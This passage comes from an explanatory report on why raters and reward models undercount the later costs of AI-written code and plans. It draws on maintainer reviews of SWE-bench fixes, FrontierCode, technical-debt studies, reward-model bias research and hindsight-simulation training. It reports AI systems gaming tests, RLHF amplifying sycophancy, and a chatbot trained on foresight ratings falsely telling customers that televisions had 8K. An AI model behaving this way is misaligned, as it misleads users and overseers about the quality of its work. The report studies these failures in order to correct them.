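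The models in the study were a poor substitute for these experts. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 of them to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and separately between two programs that fit the descriptions. GPT-5 mini's choice of program matched its choice of description only 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only 27%. Some smaller models seemed far more consistent, but only because they kept choosing the option in the same position. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but its choice of program changed every time the researchers swapped the order. A model's stated preference for modular, well-commented code is therefore a poor guide to which code it will reward. The same doubt applies to a reward model with maintainability among its criteria until someone tests it on real programs.

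The overall spread of GPT-5 mini's ratings was similar to the experts', but its ratings of individual pairs were often far from theirs. In one pair, both programs choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The first tries every combination, so each additional item doubles the work, and 30 items mean about a billion combinations. GPT-5 mini's rating strongly favored this program, and its explanation was that the program was simple and listed the items it had chosen. An expert slightly preferred the other, explaining that the first quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. A rater who tried both programs with five items would not have noticed this difference, because each would have answered almost instantly.

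## Code judged by its maintainers, and its later costs

Unlike the developers who compared programs for CodePrefBench and BigCodeArena, a project's maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept. They therefore have more reason to ask how much work a change will create later, and they know more about the answer. Their decisions give some idea of what other judges miss, though maintainers miss things too, some of which show up in the later history of the code they accept.

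### Passing the tests and passing review

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and the tests check whether it works.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR didn't tell them where any change came from. For each one, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it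 was to something they would merge.

In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This seems reasonable, because when maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one problem.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score after this adjustment and 35 points below it before. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts before adjustment.

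The adjustment is fairly rough because it rests on 47 changes. Chance alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects, and this would make the AI-written ones look worse by comparison. But the gap remained when METR used a looser standard, counting every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

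The gap was much larger for pytest (43 points) than for Sphinx (23) or scikit-learn (18). A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so it's impossible to tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's high standards or that maintainer's.

### Which rejections concerned upkeep

METR sorted the rejections into three main categories, plus a group with no recorded reason. A "core functionality" failure doesn't properly solve the problem, so the expected benefit is missing. A change that "breaks other code" damages something that used to work. "Code quality" covers changes that are too verbose or ignore the project's standards, and this is the category that mostly concerns upkeep.

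Better tests could catch many core functionality failures and many cases of damage to other code. These failures are also partly a selection effect, since some changes pass an imperfect test by luck. But the tests don't measure code quality at all, so a model could keep improving its test score without ever writing code that is easier to maintain.

The results show some sign of this. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more code accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the earlier model's code had failed the tests, the newer model's code was rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models. METR also estimated that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. That estimate is shaky, and it shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if only models that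 led the field at their release are counted.

Recording only one main reason per rejection probably understates maintainers' concern about upkeep, because a maintainer who finds that a change doesn't work has no need to add that it is also hard to read. But not every complaint about style points to more work later. While some conventions save future readers a lot of time, others are habits that a project could drop without harm.

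### What the comparison leaves open

METR's results show that people who know a project apply standards its tests leave out. This matters for training because AI developers often reward coding models for passing tests. The results don't show that human raters neglect costs, because METR compared maintainers with a test program. To find out about raters, someone would have to show the same changes to developers from outside the projects and see whether they accept what the maintainers reject. The developers in CodePrefBench missed most security flaws but did better on efficiency, and nobody asked them about maintainability.

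The maintainers also had less at stake than usual. Their decisions were hypothetical, and the changes went into private copies of the projects as they stood when each problem was reported, so nobody would have to maintain the accepted code. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. They may have applied their usual standards out of habit, but the experiment can't show how much stricter or more lenient they would be with code they would have to maintain.

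METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt per problem, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only a few more minutes of work to be acceptable, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, although they knew the changes had passed tests. METR asked them to ignore missing tests in the submissions, which favored the models.

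### FrontierCode and newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the benchmark FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge their code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add to the score of a solution that passes every blocker.

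One task requires a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream, where the function also prints. The output is correct, but if a maintainer later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. Before then, running the program wouldn't reveal the problem, but a maintainer reading the code could see it at once.

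The maintainers made this fault a blocker, so a solution containing it scores zero however good the rest is. A blocker is therefore a veto, rather than a cost weighted by λ as in the first section's formula. The veto guards against neglecting a cost, but it can also overweight a small one, since these lines would take only a minute or two to fix. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but a language model applies the ones about code quality, so the scores are not the maintainers' own verdicts on each solution.

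Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but a good developer would infer. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the request mentions only one, a thorough solution fixes both. The table shows some models' scores and how far each fell from its score on version 1.1.

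| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop from version 1.1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The size of the tasks and the strictness of the grading changed together, so these drops don't show how much of the difficulty concerns upkeep. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). No solution can score more than 100%, so a model's pass rate must be at least as high as its score. Fable 5.2 must therefore have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and up to about half of its attempts contained something a maintainer would refuse to merge.

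Maintainers' past decisions are also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution that Cognition uses for grading differs from the change the project merged, partly because checks kept finding subtle faults in the originals. During one check, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in merged code. So maintainers sometimes accept code with hidden faults, even though they can expect to deal with those faults later.

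### Defects that remain after merging

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for such costs in 6,299 public projects. They collected about 302,600 commits, or recorded changes, with an explicit sign that they came from one of five AI coding assistants. They ran static analyzers on the code just before and after each commit to find the problems it added, then checked whether those problems remained in the latest version of the project.

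About 9% of the commits added at least one problem. Together they added 484,366 problems, or more than 17 per affected commit. Nearly 90% of these were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change, such as unused variables or a command that silently ignores every error. The rest were probable bugs (6.0%) and security weaknesses (4.7%).

The researchers found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If the older and newer commits are otherwise similar, this suggests that developers remove most problems early and leave the rest. Developers on one project fixed an overly broad error handler within hours, while those on another took 42 days to fix an undefined variable that crashed part of the program. A third project had contained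 a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever, since December 2024.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much work the problems caused. An unused variable may sit in a file for ten years without taking up anyone's time. A problem also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, which may have taken a lot of work. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real, and the label for whether a problem had survived was right about 85% of the time.

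The study also doesn't compare AI-written code with human-written code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that code smells written by people also last a long time. The AI-assisted commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The study therefore shows that AI-written code with visible defects gets into projects and stays there, but not that it is worse than what developers would have written themselves.

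Other observational evidence is more worrying but no easier to interpret. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 academic and industry sources on technical debt, the future work that developers create when they take shortcuts. One source, an analysis of 211 million lines of code by the company GitClear, found that duplicated code increased between 2020 and 2024 while reuse of existing code fell sharply. Duplication creates work that is easy to overlook, because a bug in copied code needs fixing in every copy. But a four-year trend can have many causes besides AI.

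### An experiment on maintaining AI-assisted code

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the design in advance. Developers wrote programs, some with an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. If AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, the new developers should need more time or produce worse results.

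*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports no clear difference in how efficiently a second group of developers worked on code written with and without AI assistance. Any speed advantage for the AI-assisted code was small and statistically unreliable. This is the best evidence here on whether AI assistance makes later maintenance harder, because these developers did some of that work and couldn't choose which code they received. It counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally a burden to the developers who inherit it.

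The result may not extend to how people use AI now. Developers in the first phase used an assistant whose suggestions they could reject or tidy up. Users have less occasion to do that when an agent writes a whole pull request. The experiment also tested only one part of maintenance, adding a feature to somebody else's program. It wouldn't detect a security flaw that nobody exploited, or a design that becomes a problem only after the program has grown to ten times its size.

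### What happened when a company doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They measured output as merged pull requests per developer per month, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, using records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. In stricter comparisons, which account for changes affecting everyone in the same month, the estimated increase due to AI was about 50%.

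While the developers achieved this, the share of changes they reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. One might expect them to undo more of their changes if they had been merging poor code, so this is good evidence against an immediate collapse in quality. It comes from a company where AI tools were writing most of the code by the end.

A flat reversion rate still means more reversions in total when developers merge more changes. At a rate of 2%, a developer who merges ten changes a month has one reverted every five months on average, and a developer who merges 20 has one reverted every ten weeks or so. The company also has more code to maintain, because its codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines over roughly the same period. The study doesn't report how much of that growth came from AI.

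Counting reverts misses many of the problems that code changes cause later. Developers revert a change when they notice a serious problem, can trace it to that change, and find it easier to undo the change than to fix the problem. A slow database query or a confusing function rarely meets all three conditions. Once other code depends on a change, reverting it may take more work than living with its flaws, so some of the mistakes that create the most work are the least likely to be reverted.

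Counting merged pull requests can make upkeep look like productivity, because the count doesn't separate useful work from work that earlier changes made necessary. If the food bank's forecasting system had been built at this company, a developer would have submitted a repair each time a supplier changed its file format, and each repair would have counted as another merged pull request. In the study, the additional pull requests contained proportionally more features and bug fixes than before. Many of those fixes may have dealt with old bugs, and the flat rate of fixes after merging suggests that new code wasn't unusually faulty.

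The follow-up was also short. AI's share of pull requests rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the records end the following April, which means much of the AI-written code was less than six months old at that point. The gains were mostly in newer parts of the codebase and barely appeared in older ones, where maintenance problems have had longer to build up.

One burden was clear, and it fell on reviewers rather than the people who submitted the changes. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. That makes the flat reversion rate harder to interpret, because people can only revert mistakes they have found. Reviewers with half as much time per change may miss more of the problems that tests don't measure,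 and those problems could take years to appear.

A more informative study would randomly sample merged changes written by AI and by people, and record the hours developers spend repairing, explaining and working around each one over the next few years. The sample would include changes that nobody reverted or complained about, because problems that developers have learned to tolerate don't show up in reverts or complaints.

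## How raters' errors about cost enter a reward model

A rater who overlooks a plan's upkeep may leave one food bank with the wrong system. If a developer trains a reward model on that rater's choices, the same mistake can raise the score of every plan with similar upkeep. The damage depends on what the reward model learns from the choices and how hard the developer then optimizes for its scores.

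### What a reward model learns from raters who discount cost

Suppose that every rater perceives a plan's benefit b and cost c correctly but scores the plan b − λc, with λ below 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, their chance of choosing plan A over plan B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

D = [b(A) − b(B)] − λ[c(A) − c(B)]

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when choices follow this model, the best-fitting scores reproduce the raters' choice probabilities for practically every pair that occurs in the data. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. Each probability corresponds to exactly one value of D, so the difference between the two learned scores must equal D. The learned reward is therefore b − λc, plus a constant that is the same for all answers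 to a request. The reward model learns λ in the same way as it learns the raters' taste for clear writing, because training does not distinguish mistaken tastes from sound ones.

For example, suppose plan A has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 8, and plan B has a benefit of 7 and a cost of 3. B has the higher net value, 4 against 2, and raters who gave cost its full weight would choose A only about 12% of the time. If raters give cost only 40% of its full weight (λ = 0.4), A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.8, so they choose A about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices scores A one point above B, although A's net value is two points lower.

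Real choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the closest fit, in which pairs that raters compare more often count for more. The inconsistency that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes is one likely reason for a poor fit, because it would make λ vary between judgments. Suppose λ is 0.4 in half of the judgments and 1.6 in the other half. Raters then choose A 37% of the time, and B's lead in the reward shrinks from two points to about half a point. B stays ahead because variation that is symmetric around the correct weight weakens a preference without reversing it.

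### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but does not move it toward 12%. At λ = 0.4, the share choosing A over B would typically fall within about four percentage points of 73% with 100 independent choices, and within half a point with 10,000.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar point about raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people whose chance of choosing an answer is higher by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ, however many ratings there are. In their example, which uses assumed rather than measured numbers, a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, which turns an even split into 53% and a reward gap of zero into 0.12. The same arithmetic applies to cost. If a fifth of raters had λ = 0.4 and the rest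 had λ = 1, raters would choose plan A 24% of the time instead of 12%, and B's lead in the reward would shrink from 2 points to 1.14.

Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions may make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

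Some methods try to estimate raters' biases along with the quality of what they rate. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which each evaluator adds a personal bonus or penalty to items from a certain group. Comparisons within a group reveal quality, and comparisons across groups reveal the bias. A developer could estimate a separate λ for each rater in much the same way to find those who discount cost more than their colleagues do. But if all raters discount it equally, their choices look exactly like those of careful raters judging plans with larger benefits. Detecting a shared discount requires comparisons between plans known to have the same benefit but different costs.

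### Costs that the data can't reveal

A reward model learns nothing about λ if the two plans in each pair always cost the same. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls the features that differ within pairs a dataset's "measurable preferences", and finds that they depend heavily on how developers generate the answers. When developers sample answers repeatedly at a high randomness setting, the answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refuses. Prompting for diverse answers produces differences in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. A developer who samples two drafts of a plan for the same forecasting system may therefore collect thousands of preferences without ever having raters compare an expensive plan with a cheap one.

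Costs that are absent from the text are a harder problem because a reward model receives only the request and the answer. Two plans with identical wording get the same score, even if one food bank's suppliers change their file formats every week and the other's never do. At best, the reward model learns how raters react to words that suggest a cost, such as "six suppliers". Some of experienced raters' knowledge reaches the reward if they mark such plans down, but the reward model has no other way to learn about the cost if raters miss the hint.

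According to Lang and colleagues, if training on such a limited view produces a policy that is the best judged by what raters can see, but not the best in reality, that policy must make results look better than they are, spend resources on making good results visible, or both. Spending resources this way would add directly to implementation cost, for instance if the food bank's plan included weekly progress reports that impress raters but nobody at the food bank needs.

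### When optimization makes plans worse

A reward that undercounts cost can still be useful, because it may favor plans whose extra benefits outweigh their extra costs. Suppose an AI model drafts n plans whose benefits and costs are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and σ respectively. Ambitious plans usually achieve more and cost more, so benefits and costs have a positive correlation ρ.

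In the extreme case, raters ignore cost completely, and the most attractive plan is the one with the greatest benefit. Its benefit exceeds the average by M(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for 16 plans. Each extra unit of benefit brings ρσ extra units of cost on average, so compared with choosing a plan at random,

expected change in net value = (1 − ρσ) × M(n)

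With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 1.5, each extra unit of benefit brings 1.2 units of cost. Picking the most attractive of 16 plans therefore lowers expected net value by about 0.35, and picking from 100 lowers it by about 0.50, while the reward keeps rising. If costs varied only as much as benefits (σ = 1), each extra unit of benefit would bring 0.8 units of cost, and picking from 16 plans would raise expected net value by about 0.35 even though the raters neglect cost.

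When raters give cost some weight, the result depends on the covariance between the reward and the net value, divided by the standard deviation of the reward:

expected change in net value = M(n) × (1 − (1 + λ)ρσ + λσ²) / √(1 − 2λρσ + λ²σ²)

The table gives the results for 16 plans, with the same ρ = 0.8 and σ = 1.5.

| Weight on cost (λ) | Expected change in net value |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 |
| 0.19 | 0 |
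| 0.4 | +0.61 |
| 1 | +1.63 |

With these numbers, selection makes plans worse only if raters ignore more than four-fifths of the cost. At λ = 0.4, low enough to put plan A ahead of plan B, selection still improves the average plan, but by less than 40% of the possible gain. Independent random errors in the scores would shrink any gain or loss without changing its sign, so in this model only systematic neglect of cost can make the winning plan worse than a random one.

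#### The same condition in reinforcement learning

A similar rule applies to reinforcement learning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes training with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers prove that mild training of this kind makes a property more common if the property is positively correlated with the reward among the original model's answers. They study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any property that can be expressed as a number, including implementation cost.

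The strength of the penalty determines how much a given error matters. In the example of plans A and B, the raters' neglect moved the reward gap by three points in A's favor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for ideally trained models. Under that formula, an error of this size would multiply the odds of A over B by about 20 if the penalty had strength 1, and by about 400 if the penalty were half as strong.

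Shapira and colleagues also show that strong optimization can have the opposite effect from mild optimization. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of 20 plans, ten cheap and ten expensive. The cheap plans all score 0, nine of the expensive ones score −1, and the tenth, which raters badly misjudged, scores 5. Expensive plans average −0.4, which might lead a developer to conclude that the reward model penalizes cost, and picking the higher-scoring of two drafts reduces the share of expensive plans from 50% to 30%. But picking the highest-scoring of 16 raises it to 56%, and of 64 to 96%, because the drafts are increasingly likely to include the overrated plan.

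Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on many questions. For each one, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from more candidates increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others. The theory therefore predicted the direction of change for one known bias, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with costs.

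### How raters and reward models treat uncertainty

The closest evidence on cost disclosure concerns expressions of uncertainty, which, like costs, are unwelcome information that an honest answer may need to include. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined preference datasets used to train an open-source reward model. Phrases like "I'm not sure" were a little more common in the answers raters rejected (5.02%) than in the ones they chose (4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also slightly preferred plain text to text that stressed certainty.

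The reward model reacted much more strongly to hedging than people did. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a hedged answer with that average score would have less than a 1% chance of beating the average plain one. The comparison with people is rough, because the capital-city texts were short templates that differed in little except the hedge, while the answers in the datasets differed in many ways.

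If a plan doesn't mention upkeep, a rater could assume it needs hardly any. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI agent's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign of confidence.

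#### Preferences differ between datasets

Movva and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for such tastes without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They trained a small neural network to identify how the two answers in a pair differed, had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated its effect on raters' choices after controlling for length. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised that chance by 12 points.

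The second result is more relevant, since a plan that omits its drawbacks is framed this way. But in a third dataset, Reddit users preferred answers that stressed harms and negative consequences. A developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, trains the reward model on conflicting preferences.

Raters can also appear to dislike a topic when it is only irrelevant to the request. Community Alignment raters strongly disfavored answers that emphasized environmental sustainability (−34 points), although most of them described their politics as center or left-leaning. Judging from the examples, sustainability usually seems to have been irrelevant to the request, such as one for help building a website. Raters might reject warnings about upkeep for the same reason if most of the requests were for one-off tasks. A reward model could then penalize those warnings in plans for systems that have to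 last ten years.

#### A correction for hedging

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that newer reward models still penalize hedging. They tested five models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had examined and one that led a standard ranking. Each model compared right and wrong answers to questions from four collections covering general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

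The correction changes the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The models became fairer to hedged answers, and their average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Each corrected model tended to favor the direct version of an answer when it could identify the right answer and the hedged version when it couldn't, which is roughly what one would want.

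This method works less well when the unwanted signal is mixed with a useful one. In a second test, the researchers labeled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the models preferred high confidence for correct answers. Removing the confidence signals completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Every method they tried for removing agreement with users' mistakes also reduced justified agreement or caused other problems.

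Cost would probably be one of the difficult cases. Plans that mention heavy upkeep usually do need it, so the direction that represents mentions of cost would also carry much of the reward model's information about actual cost. Removing that direction might stop the model from penalizing plans that are honest about cost, but it could also push the model's λ toward zero.

### Changing one feature at a time

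A correlation in a preference dataset can't show whether raters reacted to a feature or to something that comes with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness.

To make each pair, a language model first rewrites an answer to add the feature, for example by inserting jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove it. Rewriting can also change other things, such as the tone, so the researchers compare two versions that have both been rewritten, rather than comparing the first rewrite with the original. *RATE* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that estimates from one rewrite differ significantly from estimates from two.

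Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature and compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose vague answers considerably more often than people did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

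Reward models exaggerated only some human preferences. They chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They were also close to people in how often they chose flattering agreement, which people chose roughly 50% of the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time.

The jargon result suggests how a reward model can learn a preference that its raters don't have. In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, yet people usually rejected jargon when little else differed. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise, and the reward model apparently learned to give some reward for the jargon itself.

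The same could happen with cost. A plan's steps are easy to count, but its benefit is hard to judge. In the selection example's population of plans, each extra unit of cost comes with about 0.53 units of benefit. Raters with λ = 0.4 deduct only 0.4 for that unit, so they choose the higher-cost plan more often than not. A reward model that could detect cost but not benefit would learn to reward cost, although every rater dislikes it. This may partly explain why the reward models in the Planorama study scored plans with more steps higher when users favored fewer. A reward model's effective λ can thus be lower than its raters' λ, or even negative.

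Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with 500 to 1,000 artificial pairs per feature, in which the rejected answer had the feature and the chosen one didn't. Disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by only 3 points for length and rose slightly for lists and flattery, but these three changes could be chance. They think the rises occurred because the training overcorrected preferences that the models hadn't exaggerated. Anyone retraining a reward model to give more weight to cost should therefore first measure how much weight it already gives.

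### A paired edit for cost disclosure

The studies of hedging can't show that raters or reward models penalize plans for stating their costs, because stating a cost is different from expressing uncertainty. Raters who dislike "I'm not sure this will work" might welcome "staff will spend seven hours a week repairing the data feeds", which can be definite, specific and true.

A paired edit could test this directly, though nobody seems to have run one. A language model would add the sentence about seven hours of repairs to the food bank's forecasting plan, then rewrite the result to remove that sentence. The system would need the same repairs in both versions, so they would differ only in whether the reader learns about the repairs. A third version would contain a neutral sentence of the same length to control for length, because Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalize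 long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for them.

A lower score for the version that states the repairs wouldn't prove that the rater made a mistake, because the rater may reasonably have expected less upkeep. The test would need many plans with accurate cost figures. If raters' guesses are right on average when a plan doesn't state its upkeep, disclosure should raise some scores and lower others by about the same amount. If disclosure lowers scores on average, and by more than the neutral sentence does, raters either assume too little upkeep or dislike reading about it.

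Two more edits would measure λ. One would raise the stated upkeep from one hour a week to seven, and the other would reduce the stated savings from ten hours a week to four. Each makes the plan worse by six hours a week, so a reward model with λ = 1 would lower the plan's score equally for both. If the extra upkeep lowers the score by 2.4 points and the lost savings lower it by 6, λ is 0.4.

Raters should judge the same pairs, and researchers should convert their choices into score differences using the Bradley-Terry formula. If the raters' λ is also 0.4, the reward model has learned their discount accurately, and fixing it has to start with the ratings. If it is close to 1, the discount came from the reward model's training, and better raters would not remove it.

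## Training on ratings given before and after the outcome

When raters misjudge a plan's implementation costs, a developer could collect ratings after those costs appear, but waiting is rarely practical. A food bank might need a year to learn how much upkeep its forecasting system takes, and it would be wrong to let people follow bad advice just to collect ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), based mostly at Princeton University, tried a quicker substitute called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model simulates what happens after someone acts on the advice, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

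### Foresight value and hindsight value

A foresight rating is one that a person gives before the consequences are known, and a hindsight rating is one they give after seeing real or simulated consequences. Liang and colleagues treat both as estimates of the same quantity. Counting from the moment when the user acts on the advice, that quantity is

U = r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + … + γᴺr(N)

where r(t) is how good or bad period t turns out for the user, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later periods count for less, and N is the last period included. U is the hindsight value. The foresight value is what a person expects U to be, given what they believe after talking to the AI. An AI model can therefore raise the foresight value without improving anything, simply by making the person more optimistic. If a plan says that the forecasting system practically runs itself, the food bank's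 manager might expect it to save ten hours a week, when the net saving will be three.

Advice can also affect a simulated outcome, but in the theory only through what the person decides to do. The manager may choose the forecasting system because of the cheerful description, but the description doesn't improve the simulated weeks that follow. Here the raters make mistakes about the future, which is slightly different from the problem Lang and colleagues studied, where raters saw only part of what an AI assistant had already done.

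### A chatbot that recommends televisions

In each round of the procedure, a customer asks a chatbot for advice, decides what to buy, sees a simulated outcome and rates the service. The developers then train the chatbot on the ratings. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on ratings that customers gave before seeing any outcome.

In a typical scenario, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The customer may see the prices but can't see the other features, so they have to ask the chatbot, which has a list of them. Sometimes the list doesn't give the resolution. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K. The chatbot trained on foresight ratings said two did, and the customer bought the cheaper one. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said none did, and the customer bought nothing.

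The researchers scored each result on a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. If the customer does care, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $800 when a suitable item was available for $400 scores 0.5.

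This penalizes overspending only mildly. A customer who pays $4,000 for something available at $400 still scores 0.1, which is higher than the score for leaving without it. True utility therefore measures well whether people got what they needed, but only weakly reflects how much they paid.

The training ratings came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. Playing the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and then said which store had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and trained on 10,000 of them. In some runs they trained a reward model first, as is standard. In others they used direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a reward model.

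They also tried partial hindsight, where the customer learned only limited facts, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement, and full hindsight, where the customer learned everything about the options. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (reward model) | True utility (reward model) | Satisfaction (direct) | True utility (direct) |
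|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Foresight training produced almost perfect satisfaction, but the average true utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so customers bought unsuitable items at least 71% of the time. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction rose and true utility fell over the course of foresight training, whereas both rose when the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings.

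### The test with 200 people

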